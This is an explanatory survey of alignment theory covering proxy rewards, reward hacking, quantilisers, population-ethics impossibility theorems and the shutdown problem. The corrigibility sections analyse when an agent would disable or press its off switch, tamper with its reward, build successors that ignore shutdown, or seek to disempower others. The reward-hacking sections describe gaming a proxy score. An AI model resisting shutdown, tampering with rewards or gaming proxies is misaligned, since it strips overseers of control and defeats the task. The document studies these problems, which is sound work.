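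One direction is simple. A function that increases with every attribute always has its best state on the frontier, so if the human values the whole frontier above η, no tradeoff proxy can take her to η. For the other direction, Cross and colleagues pick any frontier state and construct an increasing function that is highest only there. They draw a surface that touches the feasible region only at that state and give every point on the surface the same score.

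In one example, a restaurant agent buys ingredients and prepares meals. Its designers trained it to optimize for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget, it can make many cheap meals or fewer good ones. Every point on the curved edge of the feasible region is optimal for some tradeoff proxy, including the point where the agent serves as many meals as possible and customer satisfaction is zero.

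A small error in the weights can harm the human as much as omitting a term. In the previous section's exponential example, a and b share 10 units and the human wants 5 of each. If the proxy is 1.1a + b, each unit moved from b to a raises the score by 0.1, so the robot moves as much as it can. It ends in the same state as it would if the proxy had omitted b.

The test does guarantee that the agent ends up on the frontier. The restaurant could do worse than serve many bad meals, for example by serving nobody. A tradeoff proxy can bring the human down to her worst feasible state only if there is a feasible state compared with which every other feasible state is higher on some attribute and lower on another. The top-left and bottom-right corners of a downward-sloping rhombus are examples. Cross and colleagues call this possible but not very natural. They think the same of regions where every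 tradeoff proxy is safe, such as a rectangle, where all attributes can be at their highest together.

### How likely is a catastrophic proxy?

These existence theorems show that a catastrophic function can pass, but they do not show that every function that passes is catastrophic, or that training is likely to produce a catastrophic one. Cross and colleagues call the spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned under a strong proxy condition.

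To calculate the probability of catastrophe, we need a prior over the proxies that training might produce. At the railway junction, suppose training gets exactly one state wrong, chosen at random, and gives it a random utility between 0 and 1. The result is catastrophic only if that state is the crash and its new utility is above 0.9, so the probability is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%. If the training data contained no crashes and the error is therefore always in the crash state, the probability is 10%.

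Cross and colleagues consider a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to functions that a short program can compute. They cite evidence that machine-learning models tend towards simple functions. However, a program's length depends on the programming language (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine). The spiked function is extremely simple in a language that has a one-letter command for it, but its shortest program might be very long in another language. This choice can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small, so any useful estimate would have to start from the biases of an actual training process.

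Their research group, Dovetail Research, has also stated a less formal view in *Formalizing the fragility of values*. It points out that small changes in values usually have small effects, but predicts that a non-trivial fraction of the approximate values an AI system might really end up with would lead to catastrophe under plausible amounts of optimisation. It also predicts that a non-trivial fraction would lead to a good outcome. The theorems do not settle this conjecture.

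*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer to a general claim about proxies. It measures a proxy by how many bits of information it carries about the true reward function. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe, and does worse than a policy chosen without any information about the true reward. But if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, a few bits can be enough for maximising some proxy to improve on the status quo.

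### When a higher score can mean a worse result

An older theorem applies to every imperfect proxy, but its conclusion is much milder than catastrophe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if some policy earns more than another under the first function but less under the second. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, and improving the proxy score can never reduce the true reward.

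"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy hackable if a change in behavior can raise the proxy score while lowering the true utility. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot simply decides which rooms to clean, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any gain in proxy score is worth at least 1 to the owner and skipping the kitchen loses the owner at most 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

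Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

An unhackable proxy can become hackable when the robot can also act at random. In the earlier case, all rooms are worth 1 and the proxy omits only the kitchen. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans only the attic with probability 0.1, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.1 on both. The second robot has a higher proxy score but a lower true reward, so the proxy is hackable.

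Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises the expected return under one function while lowering it under the other. Their abstract mentions only the first exception. A constant proxy gives no guidance, and a proxy with the same ranking is as hard to specify as the true reward.

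The proof relies on expected reward being linear in a policy's visit counts, which are the average number of times the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits given less weight. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, the policies with the same expected total reward lie on a flat sheet, and the sheets for different totals are parallel.

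Two reward functions that rank policies differently have sheets at different angles, or sheets that rise in opposite directions. Either way, there is a direction in which one total rises and the other falls. If the set of policies has room to move in every direction around some point, two policies along that direction form a hackable pair. Part of the proof is to show that such room exists, which is not obvious because randomising actions at each step differs from choosing one policy at random and sticking to it. In a hallway, a robot that randomises at each step wanders back and forth, while one that picks a policy at random and sticks to it walks steadily left or right.

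The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. This is because each of these sets contains some policy along with every policy close enough to it.

The answer is different for a finite set of policies, which consists of isolated points. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any reward function and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, a useful unhackable proxy with a different ranking exists. They find one by gradually changing the true reward until two policies are tied, just before they would swap places. In the cleaning example, we can lower the kitchen's weight from 1 to 0, at which point the kitchen no longer affects the proxy reward. This is safe if the robot does not randomise, but any negative weight would reward leaving the kitchen dirty.

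*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable over a set of only two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a trusted reference policy. If the optimal policy earns more proxy reward than the reference policy, it also earns at least as much true reward. The result doesn't rule out the proxy misranking other policies, which an agent might pass through during training.

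Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, and note that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference in true reward is tiny. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, such as one where a dishwashing robot happens to solve climate change, though a robot is very unlikely to discover such a policy by chance. They suggest counting only differences above some threshold, or weighting each pair by how likely training is to encounter it.

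### Quantilisers

If the proxy can't be made safe to maximise, the agent can optimise it less strongly. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do this, called a *quantiliser*. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the quantiliser ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top n%.

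Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states to choose from. Of these, 999 are worth 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999 to the human. The proxy ranks these correctly but places the remaining state, which is bad, above them all. A maximiser always picks the bad state. A 10% quantiliser picks at random from the top 100 states, so it picks the bad one with probability 1 in 100.

| Agent | Chance of the bad state | Average utility if the bad state is worth 0 | Average utility if the bad state is worth −100 | Average utility if the proxy is correct and the bad state is worth 0 |
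|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100% | 0 | −100 | 1.00 |
| 1% quantiliser | 10% | 0.90 | −9.10 | 0.99 |
| 10% quantiliser | 1% | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The last column shows the drawback of this protection. When the proxy is correct, the 10% quantiliser scores about 0.05 lower than the maximiser. The loss is small here because many states are nearly as good as the best one. But if exactly one of 1,000 treatments cured a disease and the rest did nothing, a maximiser with a correct proxy would always find the cure, while a 10% quantiliser would find it only one time in 100.

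A quantiliser that uses the top fraction q picks any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves this bound, which applies to very good rare actions as well as terrible ones. The bound also limits hidden costs. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that the expected cost of using a 10% quantiliser is at most ten times that of following the base distribution. In the table, a bad state worth −100 produces an average loss of 0.1 for the random chooser and 1 for the 10% quantiliser. Ten times a small cost can still be too much, and in that column the random choice is better.

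Quantilising doesn't make the proxy unhackable, because an agent allowed to take any action up to ten times as often as a person would can still vary its policy in every direction. It only limits the harm the proxy's errors can cause, and the limit is useful only if the bad action is rare in the base distribution. If the bad action makes up 5% of the base distribution and the proxy ranks it first, a 10% quantiliser takes it half the time.

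A numerical example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same dependence for other ways of limiting optimisation. It compares two cases, each with five possible outputs, an average true reward of 0.31 before optimisation, and a largest proxy error of 0.9. When the proxy overrates poor outputs that are rare at first, selecting outputs by their proxy score raises the true reward to about 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

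Carey also examines when quantilising gives the best guarantee. He divides the true reward into the part the designer wrote down and an unwritten part, and assumes the demonstrators lose on average at most k on the unwritten part. If the unwritten part can only be zero or negative, a quantiliser achieves at least its average written reward minus k/q, and for a suitable q no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the unwritten part can be very good but its losses are limited, either pure maximising or pure imitation has the best guarantee. If it is unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

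He then tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with a flawed proxy. In the Hopper task, the true reward was for staying up and moving forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the maximiser leaned over and fell. The quantilisers earned more true reward than the maximisers on all three tasks. Their results against plain imitation of human players were weaker than the abstract suggests. A 1% quantiliser did much better than imitation on Hopper, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of these was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offers a guarantee.

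Taylor also found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly when they face a series of decisions. The factor of ten applies to each decision separately, so over five decisions a 10% quantiliser can make a particular sequence of actions up to 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as under the base distribution. An agent can avoid this by choosing a whole plan at once, but then it needs a base distribution over plans.

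## Ethical principles that no single ranking can satisfy

The theorems about proxies compare a robot's utility function with the human's own. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that for some decisions there may be no satisfactory utility function for a proxy to match. His evidence comes from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems in this field, each showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy a certain set of plausible principles. Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense.

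### Arrhenius's four conditions

Welfare here means how good a life is for the person living it. Zero is neutral, levels 1 to 3 stand for lives barely worth living, and 100 stands for an excellent life. The simplest theorem Eckersley discusses has four conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal:

- Quality: there is a population of equally happy people with excellent lives that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are all barely worth living.
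- Inequality Aversion: take a group of equally well-off people and two lower welfare levels. If enough other people live at the lowest level, moving everyone to the middle level is at least as good as leaving things as they are.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
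- Dominance Addition: making all the existing people better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make a population worse.

The Quality principle rules out what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.

The conflict between the conditions appears with only four populations.

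| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare | Best-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 10 at 101 and 990 at 1 | 2,000 | 2 | 101 |
| C | 1,000 at 2 | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1,000 at 3 | 3,000 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose A is a population of the kind Quality describes. From A to B, the original ten people each gain 1, and 990 people with lives worth living join them, so B is at least as good as A by Dominance Addition. From B to C, the ten people lose 99 each and the 990 gain 1 each. If 990 people gaining is enough, C is at least as good as B by Inequality Aversion. From C to D, everyone gains 1, so D is better than C by Egalitarian Dominance. D is therefore better than A, but Quality requires A to be at least as good as D.

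The figure of 990 is only an example. Inequality Aversion requires that some number of badly-off people be enough, and that number sets the size of the group added in B. For someone who cares about total welfare, 990 is just enough, because the losses and the gains both add up to 990. If a ranking requires 5,000, we add 5,000 people instead, and C and D each have 5,010 people. The contradiction remains because Quality applies to D whatever its size. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* uses this method to prove the general result in three lines.

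A ranking can satisfy any three of the four conditions. Ranking by total welfare violates only Quality, and ranking by average welfare violates only Dominance Addition. Ranking by the best-off person violates only Inequality Aversion, and ranking all populations as equally good violates only Egalitarian Dominance.

### Learning the ranking through CIRL

Eckersley argues that having the robot learn the objective through CIRL does not avoid this problem if the robot's output is still a utility function or another complete ranking. No complete ranking can satisfy all four conditions, however it was produced.

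The conflict also appears in the data. Suppose a supervisor compares A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, and follows the relevant condition each time. Her answers form a cycle, so no utility function is consistent with all of them. A common learning method gives each option a score and assumes that people choose the higher-scoring option more often when the gap is larger. If supervisors answer the four questions equally often and always follow the conditions, each population is chosen in one comparison and rejected in another. The best-fitting scores are therefore all equal, and the robot is indifferent between C and D even though every supervisor preferred D.

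Uncertainty about θ does not solve the problem either, because a CIRL robot averages over the possible values of θ. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two possible reward functions for the human, total welfare and 100 times average welfare. The expected rewards of A, B, C and D are then 5,500, 1,100, 1,100 and 1,650. This is a complete ranking, and it violates Dominance Addition because A scores higher than B.

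If all the groups are 100 times larger, D scores 150,150 and A only 55,000, so the robot violates Quality instead. Eckersley similarly argues that a fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare could seem sensible for the present population but make average welfare almost irrelevant if the population grew a lot.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

Eckersley's first proposal is to give the agent a partial ordering, which can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Leaving a pair unranked is different from ranking both outcomes as equally good. He has in mind a person torn between two aims with no way to trade one off against the other.

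If a condition requires x to be at least as good as y and the agent leaves the pair unranked, Eckersley calls this *uncertain satisfaction*. The agent has not met the condition, but it has not ranked y above x either.

One unranked pair is not enough to escape the cycle. Suppose the agent leaves only A and D unranked and follows the conditions on the other three pairs. It then ranks B at least as high as A, C at least as high as B, and D above C. A partial ordering is still transitive, so the agent must rank D above A, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unranked.

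The same argument works for any other pair in the cycle and for cycles of any length. The remaining comparisons always form a chain from one member of the pair to the other. This proves Eckersley's theorem that *an agent with a partial ordering can avoid violating any condition in such a cycle only if it leaves at least two of them uncertain*.

Leaving two comparisons in this cycle uncertain is enough to avoid it. The agent can rank D above C, and C at least as high as B, while leaving A unranked against all three. Dominance Addition and Quality are then uncertain. The agent could instead leave C and D unranked, along with another pair, but that would be hard to defend because everyone is better off in D.

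Read literally, Dominance Addition requires only that B is not worse than A, so an agent can satisfy it by leaving the two unranked. But Thomas points out that even this weaker version conflicts with Quality. If A is at least as good as D, then A is better than C and therefore better than B. So the agent still has to leave a second pair unranked.

Uncertain satisfaction is also weaker than what Arrhenius was looking for. Arrhenius (1999) proved a related theorem in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*. It has five conditions, and even a partial ordering, which allows gaps in the ranking, cannot fully satisfy all of them.

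### Probabilities over rankings

Eckersley also proposes giving the agent probabilities over complete rankings. For example, it could assign a probability of one third each to ranking populations by total welfare, by average welfare and by the welfare of the best-off person. Suppose that ties in each ranking are broken in favor of the more equal population, so C ranks above B by both total and average welfare.

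In a cycle with n conditions, every complete ranking violates at least one. The probabilities of violating each condition therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/n or more. This is Eckersley's second theorem, although he derives it by a longer route. With four conditions, the agent must give at least one of them a 25% or greater chance of being wrong. If it is certain of Egalitarian Dominance, as in the example, it must give at least one of the other three a chance of a third or more.

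The agent still needs a rule for choosing. Eckersley suggests that it could choose at random among the options that are likely enough to be best, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Or it could take the option most likely to be best if its lead is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. In the example, D is best by total welfare, A by average welfare and B by the welfare of the best-off person. Under the second rule, if the three are equally likely to be best, the agent asks for supervision. If their probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%, and the required lead were 10 percentage points, it would choose D.

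Comparing the options two at a time would bring back the cycle. B is better than A with probability 2/3, C is better than B with probability 2/3, D is certain to be better than C, and A is better than D with probability 2/3. An agent that always switched to the option more likely to be better would never settle on one.

### Which condition to give up

Some philosophers think we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion and therefore reject Quality (Eckersley cites Michael Huemer). Total welfare is a utility function that satisfies the other three conditions, so this theorem gives these philosophers no reason to avoid utility functions.

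In response, Arrhenius looks for conditions that are harder to reject. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), he replaces Quality with a logically weaker condition that is close to a denial of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. According to that conclusion, a population of excellent lives can be worse than one of terrible lives and a very large number of lives barely worth living. Ranking populations by total welfare implies this conclusion too. Ten people at −100 and 700 at 3 have a total welfare of 1,100, which is more than the 1,000 in A.

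Thomas found a mistake in the proof of Arrhenius's favoured theorem of this kind. The version he could prove has a slightly weaker conclusion, which he considers almost as repugnant.

Others may doubt Inequality Aversion, because in the step from B to C, ten people lose almost everything that makes their lives excellent while the others gain very little. Thomas describes a defence that splits the loss into small steps. At each step, one person loses a single unit of welfare so that some number of worse-off people can rise to her new level. If every step is acceptable, Inequality Aversion follows.

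However, the people who rise must later come down, and each of their losses has to benefit more people. Even if one beneficiary per loss is enough, the group doubles at each of the 99 steps from 101 to 2, growing from 10 people to about 6 × 10³⁰. This does not refute the condition, which requires only that some number be enough, but the number may be far larger than any real population.

Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to choose one condition to give up and build that choice into a high-stakes system while people are so uncertain and divided about it. This practical concern is reasonable, but the theorem alone doesn't show that every such choice is mistaken.

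### Systems that never decide who will exist

The cycle does not arise if a system cannot change how many people exist. Suppose a hospital scheduler has the same 1,000 patients in every outcome. It may have to choose among B, C and D, but A is not an option, and the conditions rank the other three consistently. Arrhenius (2017), in *Précis Population Ethics*, notes that debates about fair distribution usually assume the number and identities of the people are fixed. Policies that affect future generations can change both.

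Eckersley thinks the problem applies to systems such as autonomous weapons, risk assessment in criminal justice, and tools for allocating medical resources. He argues that the tensions behind the theorems already affect small decisions, and that competing goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness probably lead to similar conflicts. Researchers have already proved impossibility theorems about fairness, but these have their own conditions, and Arrhenius's result does not show that a particular sentencing tool meets those conditions.

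Even when a decision does affect who will exist, the rankings may agree about what to do. If only C and D are available, for example, D is better by total welfare, average welfare and the welfare of the best-off person. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* raises this possibility for climate policy. If every plausible ranking puts the same policy first, the disagreements between them make no practical difference.

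It is also uncertain which population a real policy will produce. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025), in *Population ethics under risk*, point out that philosophers have paid less attention to ranking such uncertain prospects than to ranking populations.

Where the theorem applies, adding other values to the objective does not solve the problem. Arrhenius explains that the theorem affects any moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal. A designer can include rights and fairness in the objective, but the system must still rank populations that differ only in welfare and size.

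### Acting on a partial ordering

An agent with a partial ordering still has to act when it cannot rank its best options against each other. Eckersley suggests it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the unranked options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He says none of these is ideal, though some will work in some applications. Doing nothing also has consequences, and the population it leads to may be one of the unranked options.

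Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, shows that a version of the paradox arises for choices as well as rankings. Suppose an agent must choose one of the four populations. It would be wrong to choose C because D is available and everyone is better off there. Arrhenius turns the other conditions into claims about what else must be wrong:

1. If it is wrong to choose C, it is also wrong to choose B.
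2. If it is wrong to choose B, it is also wrong to choose A.
3. If it is wrong to choose A, it is also wrong to choose D.

Every choice is then wrong. Arrhenius rejects this result because he thinks it must be at least logically possible to avoid acting wrongly. His egalitarian condition differs slightly from Inequality Aversion and requires C to have a higher average than B, so the example needs 991 extra people rather than 990. The argument holds even if "better than" is not transitive, and even if the agent does not rank outcomes.

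Suppose Eckersley's agent, with A unranked against the other three options, may choose any option unless a better one is available. It rejects B and C because D is better, but it may choose A. Its rule for choosing therefore has to violate the second claim, the choice version of Dominance Addition, even though its ranking left that condition uncertain.

Repeated choices can also leave the agent worse off. It may swap D for A because the pair is unranked, then swap A for C for the same reason, even though it ranks C below D. It can avoid this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing any option it ranks below one of them. Other researchers want agents to have gaps in their preferences so that the agents will accept shutdown.

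Eckersley conjectures that uncertain objectives would also make powerful agents safer. He thinks an agent that is certain of an open-ended objective will try to disempower others in all or almost all cases, while an agent with an uncertain objective will do so only if the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He does not prove either conjecture, and the impossibility theorems do not imply them. Having more resources could help an agent increase total welfare, average welfare and the welfare of the best-off person, so uncertainty about which of these to pursue might not remove its motive to take control.

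### Arrow's theorem and many people's rankings

Arrhenius's conditions conflict even when a single person accepts all of them. Arrow's theorem, proved by the economist Kenneth Arrow, is about combining the rankings of several people. It shows that for a finite group of at least two people and at least three options, no rule can meet all of these requirements:

- The rule turns every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking.
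- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks those two options. (This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.

With only one person, the rule can copy her ranking. This makes her a "dictator", but there is nobody else to overrule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined CIRL with one human, so Arrow's theorem becomes relevant only when a designer wants the robot to serve several people.

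Suppose three people hold the rankings from the probability example. One ranks the populations by total welfare (D, C, B, A), another by average welfare (A, D, C, B), and the third by the welfare of the best-off person (B, A, D, C). Each person's ranking is consistent, but majority voting produces a cycle, with A above D, D above C, C above B, and B above A.

Giving points avoids the cycle but violates independence. If each person gives 3 points to her first choice, 2 to her second and 1 to her third, D gets 6 points, A gets 5, B gets 4 and C gets 3. If we remove C and give 2, 1 and 0 points instead, the other three populations tie with 3 points each. The group therefore prefers D to A only when C is on the list.

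An AI system could drop some of Arrow's requirements. It could leave a pair unranked whenever people disagree, although in this example it would then rank only D above C. It could also be limited to situations where preferences have a suitable structure. For example, majority voting does not produce cycles if an odd number of people each have a favourite room temperature and like other temperatures less the further they are from it.

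Eckersley suggests that two other constraints behind Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems. One is incentive compatibility, which means that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. However, this is a condition of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a related result about voting, rather than of Arrow's theorem.

The other is that nobody can compare one person's preferences with another's. A system that could compare people's gains and losses could add them up, but knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another on her own scale is not enough. Suppose Ann gives x a utility of 10 and y a utility of 0, while Ben gives x 0 and y 1. The totals are 10 for x and 1 for y. But multiplying Ben's numbers by 20 leaves his preferences unchanged and makes the totals 10 for x and 20 for y. The system needs evidence about how Ann's units compare with Ben's.

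Arrhenius points out that making welfare comparable between people is the standard way to avoid Arrow's theorem, but that it also allows his own impossibility theorem to apply, because conditions such as Egalitarian Dominance make sense only if we can say that one person is better off than another.

A designer must also decide whose preferences to include. Eckersley worries that methods like CIRL may pool only the preferences of people who already exist. Future people would then have no say, a result he calls "dictatorship of the present".

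## Accepting shutdown under a fixed utility function

The remedies in the previous sections, such as giving a robot a better proxy or having it ask for supervision, work only if the robot lets people intervene. An agent with a fixed utility function may have a reason to stop them, because shutdown changes how much utility it can expect. How it treats its off switch depends on the value its utility function assigns to shutdown compared with continuing to run.

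### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out the problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists its four general requirements for a corrigible agent: it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

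Soares and colleagues then looked for a utility function that would make an agent with a shutdown button behave this way. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, gives their five criteria:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
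4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

The second and third criteria conflict because assigning higher utility to shutdown weakens the agent's incentive to disable the button but strengthens its incentive to press it.

### How should the designer score shutdown?

Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it continues, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. The agent can disable the button with a utility penalty of 0.1, or press it with no penalty. Let s be the utility of shutdown.

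| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × s = 7 + 0.3s |
| Disable it | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 |
| Press it | s |

The agent will leave the shutdown button alone only if the designer sets s, the score for shutdown, between about 9.67 and 10. If s is lower, disabling the button is better for the agent, and if s is higher, pressing it is better.

This window shifts when the value of continuing changes. The last column of the next table shows what the agent does if the designer has fixed the score at 9.8.

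| Value of continuing | Agent disables the button if s is below | Agent presses it if s is above | Behaviour if s = 9.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.67 | 5 | presses it |
| 10 | 9.67 | 10 | leaves it alone |
| 12 | 11.67 | 12 | disables it |
| 20 | 19.67 | 20 | disables it |

In general, if continuing is worth v, disabling the button lowers utility by c, and the chance of a press is p, the window of acceptable shutdown scores runs from v − c/p to v. The window narrows as a press becomes more likely, and at p = 0.9 its width falls from 0.33 to 0.11. Making the button harder to disable raises c and widens the window. With c = 3, even a shutdown score of 0 is acceptable, but if continuing were worth 100, c would have to be 30 for that to hold.

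### Utility indifference

The obvious solution is to adjust the score for shutdown as the value of continuing changes. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, proposed utility indifference, which adds a correction term to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. If shutdown is worth 4 and continuing is worth 10, the correction is 6. If the value of continuing rises to 12, the correction rises to 8.

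Holtman reports that Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered fail the fourth criterion, and that they concluded the problem was still wide open. Their agent had no incentive to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. An agent that expects a utility of 10 whether or not anyone presses the button loses nothing by building a successor that ignores the button, and it will build one if doing so takes slightly fewer resources. They also found that some of the designs created unwanted incentives to manipulate people.

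### Thornley's First Theorem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that apply to a broader class of agents than expected utility maximisers. The theorems concern preferences over *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions, and over *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to trajectories according to the agent's beliefs.

In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the chances of a press are 30%, 10% and 90% respectively. After a press the agent shuts down immediately, and otherwise it carries on. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, so it gives up nothing else by trying to prevent one. In the example above, the same assumption would shrink the window to the single point s = v.

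The theorem has six conditions:

- Menu-independence (Thornley's name is Option Set Independence): the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would get or choose at the next step after each action, and evaluates the action accordingly.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it tried to do to the button.
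- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it doesn't care about moving probability from one to the other. For example, it is indifferent between 10% X, 40% Y and 50% Z and 30% X, 20% Y and 50% Z.
- Transitivity: the same condition that a utility function requires, applied here to lotteries.
- Better chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X (and otherwise Y) to a lower one.

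*If an agent meets these conditions and prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it reliably tries to prevent a press. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably tries to cause one.*

By backward induction, the agent treats its three actions as a 70%, 90% and 10% chance of carrying on. If it prefers carrying on, the better-chances condition implies that the 90% chance is best. The other conditions ensure that nothing else about the actions changes this result.

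Thornley uses the theorem's conditions as a checklist for designers. An agent that didn't think one step ahead, or didn't prefer better chances of getting what it wants, would be of little use. Training an agent to dislike manipulating the button would violate the third condition. But Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the aversion was general and strong enough, because "manipulation" is a complex concept and researchers cannot predict AI systems' behaviour well.

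The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes.

### Useful agents and patient agents

The Second Theorem gives a reason to expect that useful agents will often have such a preference. Assume that an agent's preferences are menu-independent, transitive and complete. If the agent has no preference between X and Y, then any option that ranks above X in its preferences also ranks above Y, and any option that ranks below X also ranks below Y. The same holds with X and Y swapped. Completeness means that an agent with no preference between X and Y is indifferent between them, and the result then follows from transitivity.

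Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. To be useful, it should generally prefer more facts to fewer when the time of shutdown is the same. Suppose it can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory. This gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short trajectory and 3 in a long one, for instance, it prefers 4 facts in a long trajectory to 3 in a short one. It then has a reason to prevent shutdown so that it can discover one more fact.

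This result is less conclusive than the First Theorem, because a preference between a short and a long trajectory affects what the agent does about the button only if the agent ever faces a situation where the button determines which of the two occurs.

The Third Theorem is about agents that must give up utility to manipulate the button. It represents the agent's utility at each step by a number, keeps the same three conditions, and adds two more. Under *Pareto indifference*, the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at each step and the same shutdown time. Under *minimal patience*, in at least one case the agent would give up some utility now for enough extra utility later, but would not give up too much later utility for a gain now.

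Suppose the agent prefers (4, 12) to (5, 10), and (5, 10) to (6, 7), where each pair gives its utility now and later. There are three possibilities:

- If it prefers (5, 10) to (5, shutdown), it also prefers (4, 12) to (5, shutdown). It would give up 1 now to avoid shutdown later.
- If it prefers (5, shutdown) to (5, 10), it also prefers (5, shutdown) to (6, 7). It would give up 1 now to be shut down later.
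- If it is indifferent between (5, 10) and (5, shutdown), it would make both of these sacrifices.

In the first case the agent gets 12 later instead of 10, so the theorem does not show that it would give up 1 just to keep the future it already had. Thornley also shows that more patient agents will make larger sacrifices. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, describes this as a trade-off, because patience and the ability to discriminate between options make agents useful but can strengthen their incentive to manipulate the button.

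### Can a single reward meet all five criteria?

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a more sweeping result for agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards. His Proposition 1 is about a class of partially observable decision processes (POMDPs), each with three special features:

- A shutdown action leads to a state where the reward is zero forever.
- A tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant that is more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
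- Some states are catastrophic for people but have a positive reward.

No single scalar reward function can meet all five criteria across this class. Suppose the highest ordinary reward is 1, the tampered reward is 2.1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Ordinary behaviour is then worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, tampering is worth 21, and shutdown is worth 0. The agent resists shutdown because continuing is worth more, and it tampers with its reward instead of doing its task.

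Nayebi also adds a large reward that the agent can reach only through a catastrophic state, so the best policy is to cause the catastrophe. This part of the proof works only if tampering is unavailable, because the added reward is half the tampered reward.

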